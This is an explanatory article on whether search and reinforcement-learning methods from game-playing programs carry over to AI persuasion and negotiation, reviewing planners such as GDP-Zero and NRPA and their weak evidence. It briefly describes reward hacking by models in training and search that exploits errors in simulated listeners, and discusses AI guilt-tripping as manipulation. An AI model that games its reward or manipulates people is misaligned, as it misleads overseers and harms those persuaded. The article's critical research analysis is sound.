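# Do search and planning techniques from game-playing AI transfer to persuasion?

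## How do game-playing programs choose moves, and what does conversation lack?

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at one classic game after another since the 1990s. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Other programs later beat professionals at poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. Many game programs share a simple design in which a search function looks ahead at possible moves and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

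Researchers have since applied the same methods to conversations in which one side wants something from the other, such as a donation, a lower price or a change of mind. These conversations resemble games in that two parties take turns, some lines of play go better than others, and thinking ahead ought to help. But the game programs are strong because of features of games that conversation only partly shares, and identifying those features requires some knowledge of how the programs work.

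### How AlphaGo picked a move

A program could solve Go by following every possible line of play to the end, but a position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves (about 35 and 80 for chess), so no computer can do it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reduced the search with two neural networks. One was a *policy*, the rule by which a program picks its next move. It gave each legal move on the board a probability, so that the program could concentrate on the likely ones. The other was a *value function*, an estimate of how likely the current position is to end in a win. This lets a program stop searching after a few moves and use the estimate instead of playing every line out.

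DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The policy then improved through *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself. It played randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made each move in a won game more probable and each move in a lost game less probable. This is crude, because winners make bad moves too, but over many games good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do. After self-play, the policy won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate humans.

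The value network needed more care. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one final result, and a network trained on whole games simply memorised who had won. DeepMind got round this by taking 30 million positions from 30 million separate games of self-play. (A conversation has the same awkward shape: many similar moments, one result. Nobody has 30 million separate charity appeals to draw on.)

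To choose a move, AlphaGo used its two networks in a *tree search*. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates many possible continuations and favours those that turn out well. AlphaGo then played the move that its simulations had visited most often. The search did better with the policy that imitated human players than with the one from self-play, even though the self-play policy was stronger. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

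Its successor AlphaZero did without human games altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random play and the rules. A single network gave both the move probabilities **p** and the value estimate *v*. In each position a search guided by that network produced improved move probabilities **π**, and each game produced a result *z*. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to shrink the quantity

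(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the game's actual result, the second pulls the policy towards what the search found, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which produces better data for training the network further. After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a world-champion program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

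This scheme fails when cards are hidden. A chess position has the same value whoever is playing and however they reached it, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player makes it, because a bluff works only if the player does not always bluff. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduces ReBeL, a program that solves this problem by replacing the hidden cards with probabilities. If each of two players holds one card from a deck of 52, a position becomes the public betting plus 104 numbers, one for each card that each player might hold, and the program searches over these positions. The calculation assumes that each player's policy is common knowledge, so that every bet shifts the probabilities in a known way.

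### Learning from outcomes

AlphaGo's self-play is a case of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The reward for winning at Go is an *outcome reward* because it comes only at the end of the game. A *process reward* comes at each turn, for progress towards the goal.

Developers now train large language models in the same way. The policy is the model itself, and a move is the next token (a word or a piece of one). One widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and two universities introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores several attempts at the same task against their own average. Suppose a model tries one mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right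 answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt *i* then receives an "advantage",

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

which comes to about +1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, while other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

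GRPO drops AlphaGo's value network. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a learned value function to evaluate each attempt, but that network is usually about as large as the language model and is hard to train, because it has to predict the final result from a half-finished answer. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes less computation but is less precise. *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training penalizes a good step in a failed attempt along with the rest. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

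The method can work very well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it raised a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, with 16 attempts per question and about 5.3 million attempts in total. A simple rule set the reward by checking the final answer. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge for such tasks because a model in training tends to find ways of scoring well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The paper names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build, and building one for persuasive conversation is presumably at least as hard.

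### Persuasion, negotiation and manipulation

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes, intends or does by communicating with them. For example, a volunteer might persuade a listener to donate to a children's charity by explaining how it spends its money.

*Negotiation* is communication aimed at an agreement, and its outcome depends on offers and outside options as well as words. For example, a buyer might offer $150 for a television listed at $200 when a similar one is available elsewhere for $160. Some of the buyer's power comes from that alternative, not from eloquence. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes negotiation, which seeks agreement from both sides, from persuasion, which aims to change one particular person.

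*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. It is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead people to endorse their new beliefs authentically (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). As an example of manipulation, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes an AI that guilt-trips someone into donating to charity. It also shows that "bypasses reason" is an imperfect test, because people accept most of what others tell them without conscious deliberation, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

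The border matters for training because an outcome reward doesn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues sorted the tactics that volunteers used in charity appeals into ten strategies, and their "emotion appeal" covers storytelling, empathy, anger and guilt. Rewarding a program only for donations would not favor storytelling over guilt unless storytelling raised more.

### What games supply for free

The methods above lean on five things:

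- a short list of legal moves
- an exact simulator, that is, rules that fix what follows from each move
- a known winner
- cheap repetition
- an opponent whom the program can model well enough

Researchers often build and test such systems with two datasets of human conversations, which can also be used to check these points against real talk. In the charity appeals that Wang and colleagues collected, one online worker tried to persuade another to give part of the task's pay to Save the Children. In the negotiations from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), two people played buyer and seller and bargained over the price of an item from the classified-ads site Craigslist.

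The Craigslist listings use a vocabulary of 12,872 words, which allows about 10⁴¹ possible ten-word replies. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody can list the ones that aren't. Researchers therefore narrow the choice, usually by using *dialogue acts*, which are labelled types of conversational move. "Can you lower the price some? How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150), and a program can search over such acts much as it would over chess moves. The act doesn't specify the rest of the turn, including any reason the buyer gives for the price. That may be tolerable in haggling, but in a charity appeal the label "emotion appeal" leaves out nearly everything that decides whether the appeal works.

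Tree search has had mixed results in mathematics, where solutions are also written as text. DeepSeek tried it when training its reasoning models and gave it up, in part because the space of possible text is so much larger than that of chess. *DeepSearch* (2025) did use tree search in training, by treating each chunk of 256 tokens as one move, which limits a solution to about 64 moves. So an unbounded space of replies makes search harder but not necessarily impossible.

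The missing simulator looks more serious. The rules of Go determine the board after any move. In a conversation, what changes is partly inside the listener's head, and no rule determines how a given sentence will change it. Poker programs handle hidden information, but two-player Texas hold'em has at most about 1.6 million combinations of hidden cards, as Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Their own program reached superhuman strength at a chess variant with far more hidden information, but the rules of that game still define every possible hidden position. They count negotiation among the real-world settings where information is hidden, though no rules define a listener's possible reasons for saying no. The common substitute is a *user simulator*, a model that plays the human side of the conversation.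 The quality of the planning then depends on how closely the simulator resembles people.

It is also hard to tell who won a conversation. Wang and colleagues identified 236 people who agreed to donate during the annotated conversations, but 88 of them gave nothing when they later entered an amount privately. (That is 37%. The paper reports 43%, which does not match its own counts.) A program rewarded for each spoken "yes" would have learned to treat those 88 conversations as successes. A negotiation ends in a price, but whether that price is good depends on the least the seller would have taken and the most the buyer would have paid, and the Craigslist data do not record those limits. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) follows an earlier convention and sets the seller's limit at 70% of the listed price and the buyer's at the full listed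 price. Under that convention, if a television listed at $200 sells for $150, the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $50. If the seller would really have accepted $100, both gained $50.

Wang and colleagues needed two months to gather 1,017 conversations, while 5.3 million attempts went into DeepSeek's model. More money could narrow that gap, but it could not make a conversation repeatable. GRPO compares several attempts at the *same* task, and tree search goes back to the same position to try another move. After a failed appeal, a person has already heard and rejected one, so a second appeal does not start from the same position. A researcher can try 16 appeals on 16 people instead, but then the results reflect both the quality of each appeal and the generosity of the person who heard it. In the charity data, practical information about how to donate was associated with a higher chance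 of donation, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the information persuaded people or whether people who already meant to give asked for it. A Go program could test the effect of a move by returning to the position and continuing without it.

AlphaZero could use itself as the opponent. Self-play suits chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it has guarantees only in some games of this kind. A potential donor is not trying to defeat the volunteer, and a copy of a persuasive program is a poor stand-in for a donor. Donors also differ. In the charity data, emotional appeals had no clear effect on average but were associated with more donations among extroverts. The sample was small, and Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on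 10,101 people and found that its influence differed between public policy, finance and health, and between the United States, Britain and India.

In most of these respects, haggling is more like a game than the charity appeal is. Its offers are numbers, its result is recorded, and the other side is at least partly an opponent. If the methods transfer to conversation at all, they would probably work in haggling first.

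### Three separate claims

The claim that game-playing AI will lead to persuasive AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

*Transfer of method* is the claim that an algorithm that works in games also works in conversation. AlphaZero's method transferred between games, since the same algorithm, with nearly the same settings, mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. To show the same for persuasion, a researcher would run one language model with and without the search or the self-play training, randomly assign people to talk to one version or the other, and compare what they then believe or do. Both versions should have similar computing time and instructions, so that differences in these aren't mistaken for an effect of the method. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, lists where DeepMind has applied AlphaGo's approach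 in the ten years since the match. The list includes formal proofs, the discovery of algorithms and other scientific work, but not persuasion. A company's anniversary essay is weak evidence about what is possible, but it is suggestive that computers can check proofs and algorithms.

*Transfer of skill* is the claim that a model trained in one game does better in another game, or outside games. AlphaZero doesn't support this claim, because DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game. Skills might transfer in language models, since a single model handles bargaining, bluffing and small talk. To test this, researchers could train a model on one game and then, with no further training, compare it with its earlier version on a different task. It would also help to compare it with a model that had the same amount of training on an unrelated task, since the improvement might otherwise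 come from a more general change, such as better attention to instructions.

*Predictive value of game results* is the claim that a model's success at games predicts its success at persuading people. This could be true even if both of the other claims were false, because a generally more capable model may win more games and persuade more people without having learned anything from the games. To show it, researchers would need game scores and measured effects on people for many models, and the relationship between the two would have to hold for models that weren't used to find it. To be useful as a safety test, game scores would also have to add information that a general measure of ability doesn't provide.

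There is some reason to be wary of using game scores to predict persuasion. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated it again and decided whether to commit real money. The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics in the conversations. That count did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or their behaviour, and a score from a board game or a bargaining game is much less direct evidence about those people than a count from their own conversations.

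## Does searching ahead make a program more persuasive?

A program can search ahead in conversation, much as AlphaGo did in Go, by simulating several ways the conversation might go before it sends its next message. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes such a program for charity appeals, called GDP-Zero (goal-oriented dialogue planning with zero training). GDP-Zero uses only the April 2023 version of ChatGPT in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. It prompts ChatGPT in four ways: to propose the next move, to write the persuader's message, to reply as the listener, and to estimate whether the listener would donate.

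The task comes from PersuasionForGood, a dataset of charity appeals that Wang and colleagues collected. The human persuaders did fairly well, as 545 of the 1,017 listeners (54%) gave some of their pay. But a program can't easily learn by copying them. When Yu and colleagues tried to predict a persuader's next dialogue act from the conversation so far, their best classifiers were right only 18–25% of the time, presumably because people do different things in the same situation. Search avoids this problem because it doesn't need examples of good moves, only a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

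### How GDP-Zero chooses a message

GDP-Zero chooses among seven dialogue acts: a logical appeal, an emotional appeal, a credibility appeal citing the charity's record, a question about the listener's views, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". Yu and colleagues left out some tactics that human persuaders used, such as personal stories and promises to match the listener's gift, which would be false coming from a chatbot with no life experience or pay.

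Each simulation has four steps. The first is *selection*, in which the program starts from the current conversation and moves down a tree of possible acts. At each point it takes the act *a* with the highest score:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*N*(*a*) is the number of earlier simulations that went through the act, *Q*(*a*) is their average value, and Σ*N* is the number of simulations for all the acts at that point together. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The first term favours acts that have turned out well, and the second favours acts that the program has rarely tried. (AlphaGo's version also multiplies the second term by the probability that the policy gives the move. The example below ignores this.)

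Suppose only two acts are available and *c* is 1. After nine simulations, an emotional appeal has 6 visits and an average value of 0.50, while a credibility appeal has 3 visits and an average of 0.55. The square root of 9 is 3, so the emotional appeal scores 0.50 + 3/7, or 0.93, and the credibility appeal scores 0.55 + 3/4, or 1.30. The program tries the credibility appeal next, and would do so even if its average were only 0.20, because three visits give little evidence of its value.

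When the program reaches a point that it has not explored, it *expands* the tree. It asks ChatGPT 15 times which act should come next, adds one to every act's count so that none is zero, and turns the counts into probabilities. An act that ChatGPT picks 8 times gets a probability of 9/22, or 41%, and an act that it never picks still gets 1/22.

The next step is *evaluation*. The program adds a question to the simulated conversation, asking whether the listener would be interested in donating, and has ChatGPT answer it ten times as the listener. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. The conversation's value is the average of the ten answers, so three donations, four positive reactions, two neutral ones and one negative one give 0.45. Some other dialogue planners train a value function for this step, but GDP-Zero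 relies only on ChatGPT's simulated answers.

*Backpropagation* then passes the value back up the tree. Every act on the path gains one visit, and its average shifts towards the new value. In the example, the credibility appeal now has four visits, and its average falls from 0.55 to 0.525. Its score drops to 1.16, while the emotional appeal's rises slightly to 0.95. The credibility appeal still has the higher score, so the program selects it again for further search.

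After the simulations, GDP-Zero picks the act it visited most often. It has usually written several messages for that act, and it sends the one whose simulated conversations scored best.

### Why the tree leaves out the words

In Go, a sequence of moves leads to exactly one position, so the tree can store positions. But the same sequence of dialogue acts can lead to many different conversations. Suppose the program simulates a credibility appeal and ChatGPT, playing the listener, happens to answer that a cousin once worked for the charity and hated it. If the tree stored this answer, every later simulation of a credibility appeal would have to continue from it.

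GDP-Zero's tree therefore stores only the acts, such as "credibility appeal, then emotional appeal", and the program writes new words for them when it revisits a sequence. This is called *open-loop* search. To save time, the program keeps up to three versions of the conversation for each sequence, then reuses them. The value of a sequence is an average over several conversations, so one odd reply affects it less.

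Most of the gain from search came from this change. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the program's messages with human persuaders' messages at the same points. When Codex, another OpenAI model, wrote the program's messages, ChatGPT preferred them to the human ones 38% of the time without search, 39% with a tree that stored the words, and 45% with the open-loop tree. When ChatGPT wrote the program's messages, the figures were 87%, 88% and 91%. Without this change, then, the kind of tree search that works in Go gained only about one percentage point in dialogue.

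### What the search gained

For their main comparison, Yu and colleagues took 154 turns from 20 of the human conversations. At each turn, ChatGPT wrote one message with GDP-Zero's planning and one without, and judged which was more persuasive. If planning made no difference, ChatGPT would prefer the planned message 50% of the time. It preferred the planned message 50.7% of the time with 5 simulations per message, 50.9% with 10, 53.2% with 20, and 59.3% with 50.

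More search seems to raise the score steadily, but the score also changed with the starting value the program gave untried acts. With a starting value of 0.25 instead of zero, the program reached 57.8% with only ten simulations. With a starting value of 0.5, the score fell back to 53.0%. Either this setting matters about as much as the amount of search, or the scores are noisy.

ChatGPT is also a questionable judge of its own messages. When Yu and colleagues showed it two identical messages, it chose the first 95% of the time, so they shuffled the order in all their tests. It also tended to prefer longer messages. Planning made almost no difference when ChatGPT compared its messages with those of human persuaders. It preferred its own unplanned messages 89% of the time and its planned ones 87–91% of the time, depending on the number of simulations.

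Yu and colleagues knew that this judge might be biased, so they also ran a test with people. Online workers each chatted with one of three versions of the chatbot and then filled in a survey. The first version used GDP-Zero. The second used ChatGPT's own most likely act at each turn, with no search. The third, called RAP, followed rules written by experts. ChatGPT wrote the words in all three, so comparing the first two comes fairly close to a clean test of search. The study got 40, 35 and 36 usable surveys for the three versions.

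| Survey answer (1 to 5 unless noted) | RAP | ChatGPT without search | GDP-Zero | Reported significance of GDP-Zero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 | not significant |
| Raised my intention to donate | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 | p < 0.01 |
| Made strong arguments | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 | p < 0.05 |
| Was convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 | p < 0.01 |
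| Used diverse strategies | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.95 | not significant |
| Was manipulative | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 | p < 0.01 |
| Was natural | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 | p < 0.01 |

GDP-Zero also did significantly better on coherence. These results favour search, but less strongly than the p-values suggest. A two-sided t-test comparing GDP-Zero with plain ChatGPT, using the printed averages and standard deviations, gives p-values of about 0.01 for intention to donate, 0.04 for manipulation and 0.08 for "convincing". The survey had nine such questions, so one or two weak positives by chance would not be surprising.

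The answer closest to actual behaviour is the stated probability of donating, where the difference of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.17. Yu and colleagues did not measure real donations, and many of the people who agreed to donate in the original charity data then gave nothing.

GDP-Zero's behavior may explain its lower rating for manipulation. It asked for a donation less often than plain ChatGPT in the first five turns, and more often later. It also mixed logical, emotional and credibility appeals more evenly in the early turns. A chatbot that makes its case before asking for money probably feels less pushy. But the rating measures whether people noticed manipulation, and people who were manipulated may not have noticed it.

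### The cost of looking ahead

Search in dialogue is slow because a language model has to write every imagined reply. Each GDP-Zero simulation samples the model 25 times for the probabilities and the value alone, so producing one message with 50 simulations takes at least 1,250 samples. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one such message took 740 seconds, about 15 seconds per simulation, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second. Part of the delay came from OpenAI's limits on request rates, and running simulations in parallel would shorten it.

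Twelve minutes is too long to wait for a chatbot's reply, so GDP-Zero ran only 10 simulations per turn in the chats with people, which still took about 35 seconds. People therefore rated a version that searched much less than the one that scored 59%, though it used the starting value of 0.25 that had done well in the earlier test. Seven acts make 49 possible sequences of two acts and 343 of three, so with 10 simulations the program mostly compared possible next messages and explored little of what might follow them.

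Searching in advance can avoid the delay. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) uses tree search to find better and worse replies, then trains the dialogue model on them so that it can answer without searching. An earlier study instead reduced the computation needed for simulations by giving up free text.

### A search over prepared arguments

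*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a chatbot that argued with British participants about university tuition fees, then £9,000 a year. It always took the side opposite the participant's. The researchers had written 146 short arguments and recorded which ones counter which, so the possible conversations formed a fixed graph. The chatbot made an argument, the participant chose objections from a menu, and the chatbot answered with counterarguments from the graph. Simulating such a conversation requires no new text, so the program could run 1,000 simulations and reply within 0.5 to 5 seconds.

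The search also used a model of the participant, which, unlike the simulated listener in GDP-Zero, was based on data from people. About 1,000 other people had rated how much they believed the arguments. Further groups had identified the concerns each argument touched on, such as student finances or fairness, and ranked those concerns. The program predicted each participant's ranking from a short personality test and some personal details. It then searched for a conversation that would address the participant's likely concerns and lead to a high predicted belief in the chatbot's conclusion.

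The researchers compared this system with one that picked its counterarguments at random. Participants rated their opinion from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation. On average, the 126 people who talked to the search system moved 0.162 towards its position, and the 119 who talked to the random one moved 0.139 towards its position.

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the search system was better because the change was statistically significant in its group (p = 0.018) but not in the other (p = 0.836). This does not show that the two systems differ, because each test only compares one group's change with zero, and two nearly equal changes can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. For example, if one group moved by 0.16 with a margin of error of 0.14, and the other by 0.14 with a margin of 0.16, only the first change would be significant, yet the difference between them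 would be 0.02 with a margin of about 0.21. To show that one system beats the other, the researchers would have had to test the difference itself, which was tiny, at 0.023 on a six-point scale.

The detailed results also give little support for search. The search system moved slightly more people towards its position than the random system did (52% versus 49%), but also more people away from it (41% versus 37%). In dialogues where the chatbot had an answer to everything the participant raised, the random system did better, with an average shift of 0.203 versus 0.165. Its overall result was worse because it left some objections unanswered far more often. The search system's small advantage may therefore come from leaving fewer objections unanswered. However, people whose objections were all answered may differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is uncertain too.

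Even if the search system had clearly beaten the random one, the cause would have been uncertain, because the random system lacked both the search and the model of the participant. In an earlier study with 100 participants, Hadoux and Hunter chose the counterargument that best matched a person's concerns, without looking ahead, and reported that this was more persuasive than choosing at random. A fair test of search would compare it with this matching method.

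### Planners that learn while they search

Papers on later planners report much larger gains than GDP-Zero's. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies nested rollout policy adaptation (NRPA) to dialogue. (The lead author is not the Wang of the charity dataset.) A *rollout* is one simulation of the rest of the conversation. NRPA gives every dialogue act a weight, and acts with higher weights come up more often in the rollouts. After each rollout, the program adjusts the weights to make the acts in the best conversation found so far more likely.

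For each act in that best conversation, the program lowers every act's weight by α times its current probability, then adds α to the weight of the act the conversation used. With four equally likely acts and α = 1, one step raises the favoured act's probability from 25% to 48%. At level 1, the program does this for up to ten rollouts. At level 2, it runs up to ten level-1 searches, each starting from the weights the previous ones produced, so it can simulate up to 100 conversations for one message. A rollout earns 1 point if it reaches the goal, minus 0.001 for each turn.

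*UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the method to varied listeners. The group created 300 simulated users for each task, with different personalities and decision-making styles. In the charity task, these users could resist by doubting the organisation, stalling or explaining why they could not afford to give. The planner uses a portrait of the user when it simulates replies.

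| Planner and task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Baselines | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRPA, charity appeals: share of turns preferred to ChatGPT's | 68.6% | 77.5% | GDP-Zero 58.7% | ChatGPT |
| NRPA, emotional support: share of turns preferred to ChatGPT's | 63.4% | 74.5% | GDP-Zero 52.0% | ChatGPT |
| NRPA, haggling: deals reached | 100% | 100% | plain prompting 38% | simulated conversations |
| UP-NRPA, charity appeals: listeners who agree to donate | 97.5% | 100% | plain prompting 46.8%, GDP-Zero 32.8% | simulated conversations |
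| UP-NRPA, haggling: deals reached | 91.0% | 97.9% | NRPA 98.9% and 100% | simulated conversations |

More search also kept improving results. When UP-NRPA went from 5 to 20 rollouts at level 1, its success rate rose from 75% to 97.5% in charity appeals and from 72% to 91% in haggling. On the first task in the table, NRPA took 239 seconds per message at level 1, less than half as long as GDP-Zero with 50 simulations, and 1,039 seconds at level 2.

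The baselines are not all comparable, because they used different language models and one of the strongest was tested on simpler simulated users. That baseline, a planner called DialogXpert, had already reached 91% in charity appeals. A more serious limitation is that neither study tested persuasion on real people. For NRPA, three annotators compared samples of output from levels 1 and 2. For the later study, three annotators compared UP-NRPA with NRPA on emotional support and haggling, and compared UP-NRPA's own two levels on charity appeals. The annotators generally preferred the newer or deeper version, but none of them compared either planner with a chatbot that did not search.

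Some of the scores are also too good to be realistic. UP-NRPA persuaded every simulated listener to donate, in about four turns on average, while human persuaders succeeded with 54% of real listeners in conversations of about ten turns. In a tutoring task, NRPA taught its simulated student to translate a phrase into Italian every time, in 1.03 turns on average. The student was a language model that already knew Italian and had been instructed to forget the answer. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which combines tree search with a trained policy, describes its own very short successful dialogues as "clearly unrealistic".

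In haggling, search can produce faster or more frequent deals at worse prices for the buyer. NRPA earns a point for any deal and loses a little for each turn, whatever the price, so a buyer can score well by giving in quickly. With ChatGPT as the underlying model, level 2 reached deals faster than level 1, but the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' target prices fell from 0.64 to 0.52. With GPT-4o mini the share hardly changed. He and colleagues' planner shows a similar trade-off. Its trained policy alone closed 74% of deals, with a buyer's share of 0.41 (counting failed deals as zero). Adding tree search raised the closing rate to 97% but lowered the share to 0.27.

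### Is the program only optimising its own guesses?

In GDP-Zero, one language model proposes the acts, writes the messages, plays the listener and judges the result. The NRPA planners instead sample acts using weights learned from conversations in which a language model writes both sides and judges the result. If the model's predictions of how people respond are wrong, more search may just find the messages that best exploit those errors. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, also links the value of tree search to how reliable the evaluation is.

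AlphaGo also relied on its own estimates, but it had learned them from game results determined by the rules of Go, and near the end of a game its search could reach actual wins and losses. In a simulated charity appeal, the search can reach only more text generated by the language model.

If all seven of GDP-Zero's acts were equally good, and each estimate of an act's value had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best-looking act would appear, on average, 0.27 better than it is. Random errors, unlike systematic ones, shrink when a program averages over more simulations, as GDP-Zero does. NRPA is more vulnerable to random errors because it learns from the single best rollout. Researchers had earlier used it on puzzles such as finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman, where a good solution remains good however the program found it. In a conversation, the best of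 100 rollouts may score highest only because its simulated listener happened to be the most agreeable.

Running more simulations doesn't remove a systematic error in the simulated listener, because every simulation shares it. If simulated listeners respond to emotional appeals more readily than people do, each additional simulation will make the program more confident that emotional appeals work. Some evidence suggests that simulated listeners do make such errors. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) finds that a plain language-model listener responds too readily to a naive persuader, and that the choice of simulated listener changes which persuader looks best.

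The clearest sign that planning may not help is GDP-Zero's performance with varied listeners. It persuaded 33% of the simulated users in UP-NRPA's comparison, while plain prompting persuaded 47%, so planning around one generic listener may have been worse than not planning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strength Lies in Differences!* that planners trained on a single simulated user become rigid with others. They tested a trained planner on 300 varied users and found that it persuaded 53% of those with one decision-making style and 12% of those with another. UP-NRPA addresses this by varying the listeners, but the same language model still plays both persuader and listener, so any mistake it makes about people in general remains.

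The objection is incomplete, though, because the online workers who chatted with GDP-Zero were real people, and they rated it higher than plain ChatGPT on several counts. A model may be better at recognising a persuasive message than at writing one on the first try, just as many people can recognise a good speech without being able to give one. If so, search uses knowledge that the model has but doesn't apply in its first draft. How much search can add then depends on how good that knowledge is, and GDP-Zero relied on the knowledge of a 2023 model.

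It is unknown whether more search makes a program more persuasive to people. Persuasion has risen with the number of simulations only in tests with language-model judges or simulated users, and the people in Yu and colleagues' study talked only to the version that ran ten. It is also unclear whether that version did better because it looked ahead. GDP-Zero drafts several messages and sends the best-scoring one, which a program can do without simulating later turns, as researchers have tried in political persuasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that language models can persuade people without planning around what the listener knows and wants. Comparing GDP-Zero with a version that writes as many drafts but scores them without simulating later turns, in a test on people with real money to give, would show how much of the gain comes from search.

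## Can a program learn to judge whether a conversation is going well?

GDP-Zero relied on ChatGPT's estimate of how likely the simulated listener was to donate. AlphaGo learned from the results of games to estimate its chance of winning. If a program could learn to judge conversations from their outcomes, it might choose good messages with little or no search.

Learning to judge whether a conversation is going well is difficult because a conversation has many messages but only one result. If a listener agrees to donate after ten messages, the program can't tell from the "yes" which of the ten helped. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

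Suppose a listener has a 0.2 chance of agreeing to donate before the appeal starts, and the persuader then sends three messages:

| Message | Chance of agreeing afterwards | Outcome reward if the listener agrees | Outcome reward if the listener refuses | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the listener cares about | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Tries to make the listener feel guilty | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
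| Explains how the charity spends its money | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |

Under an outcome reward, all three messages share the credit for a yes or the blame for a no. The guilt trip made a donation less likely, but 70% of conversations like this one end in a yes, so training would usually reinforce it. As with AlphaGo's bad moves in won games, the error averages out only over many conversations. A process reward penalizes the guilt trip immediately. The three process rewards add up to 0.5, the total rise from 0.2 to 0.7, so a persuader can't increase the total reward by lowering the chance of a donation and raising it again.

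Nobody can observe these chances, so the program needs a value function to estimate them. Researchers have tried learning a value function from recorded conversations, training a small planner through simulated conversations, and measuring the simulated listener's beliefs directly.

### Learning from recorded conversations

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of recorded conversations and holds no new ones. It works backwards from the endings. If *s* is the conversation so far and *a* is the next message, training moves the estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

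*r* + *γV*(*s*′)

where *r* is any reward received at that point, *V*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the conversation after the listener replies, and *γ* is a number such as 0.99 that makes distant rewards count slightly less. In the example, the guilt trip earns nothing immediately and leads to a conversation worth 0.4, so its value moves towards 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.40.

A program that learns from recorded conversations can combine parts of different ones. Suppose one persuader got a sceptic interested but asked for money clumsily and received nothing, while another asked well but spoke to someone who was interested from the start. Neither conversation alone shows how to get a donation from a sceptic, but the program can learn the first half from one and the second half from the other. The main danger is that it will overrate messages nobody tried, because the records contain no results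 to correct those estimates. Offline methods therefore make their estimates deliberately pessimistic.

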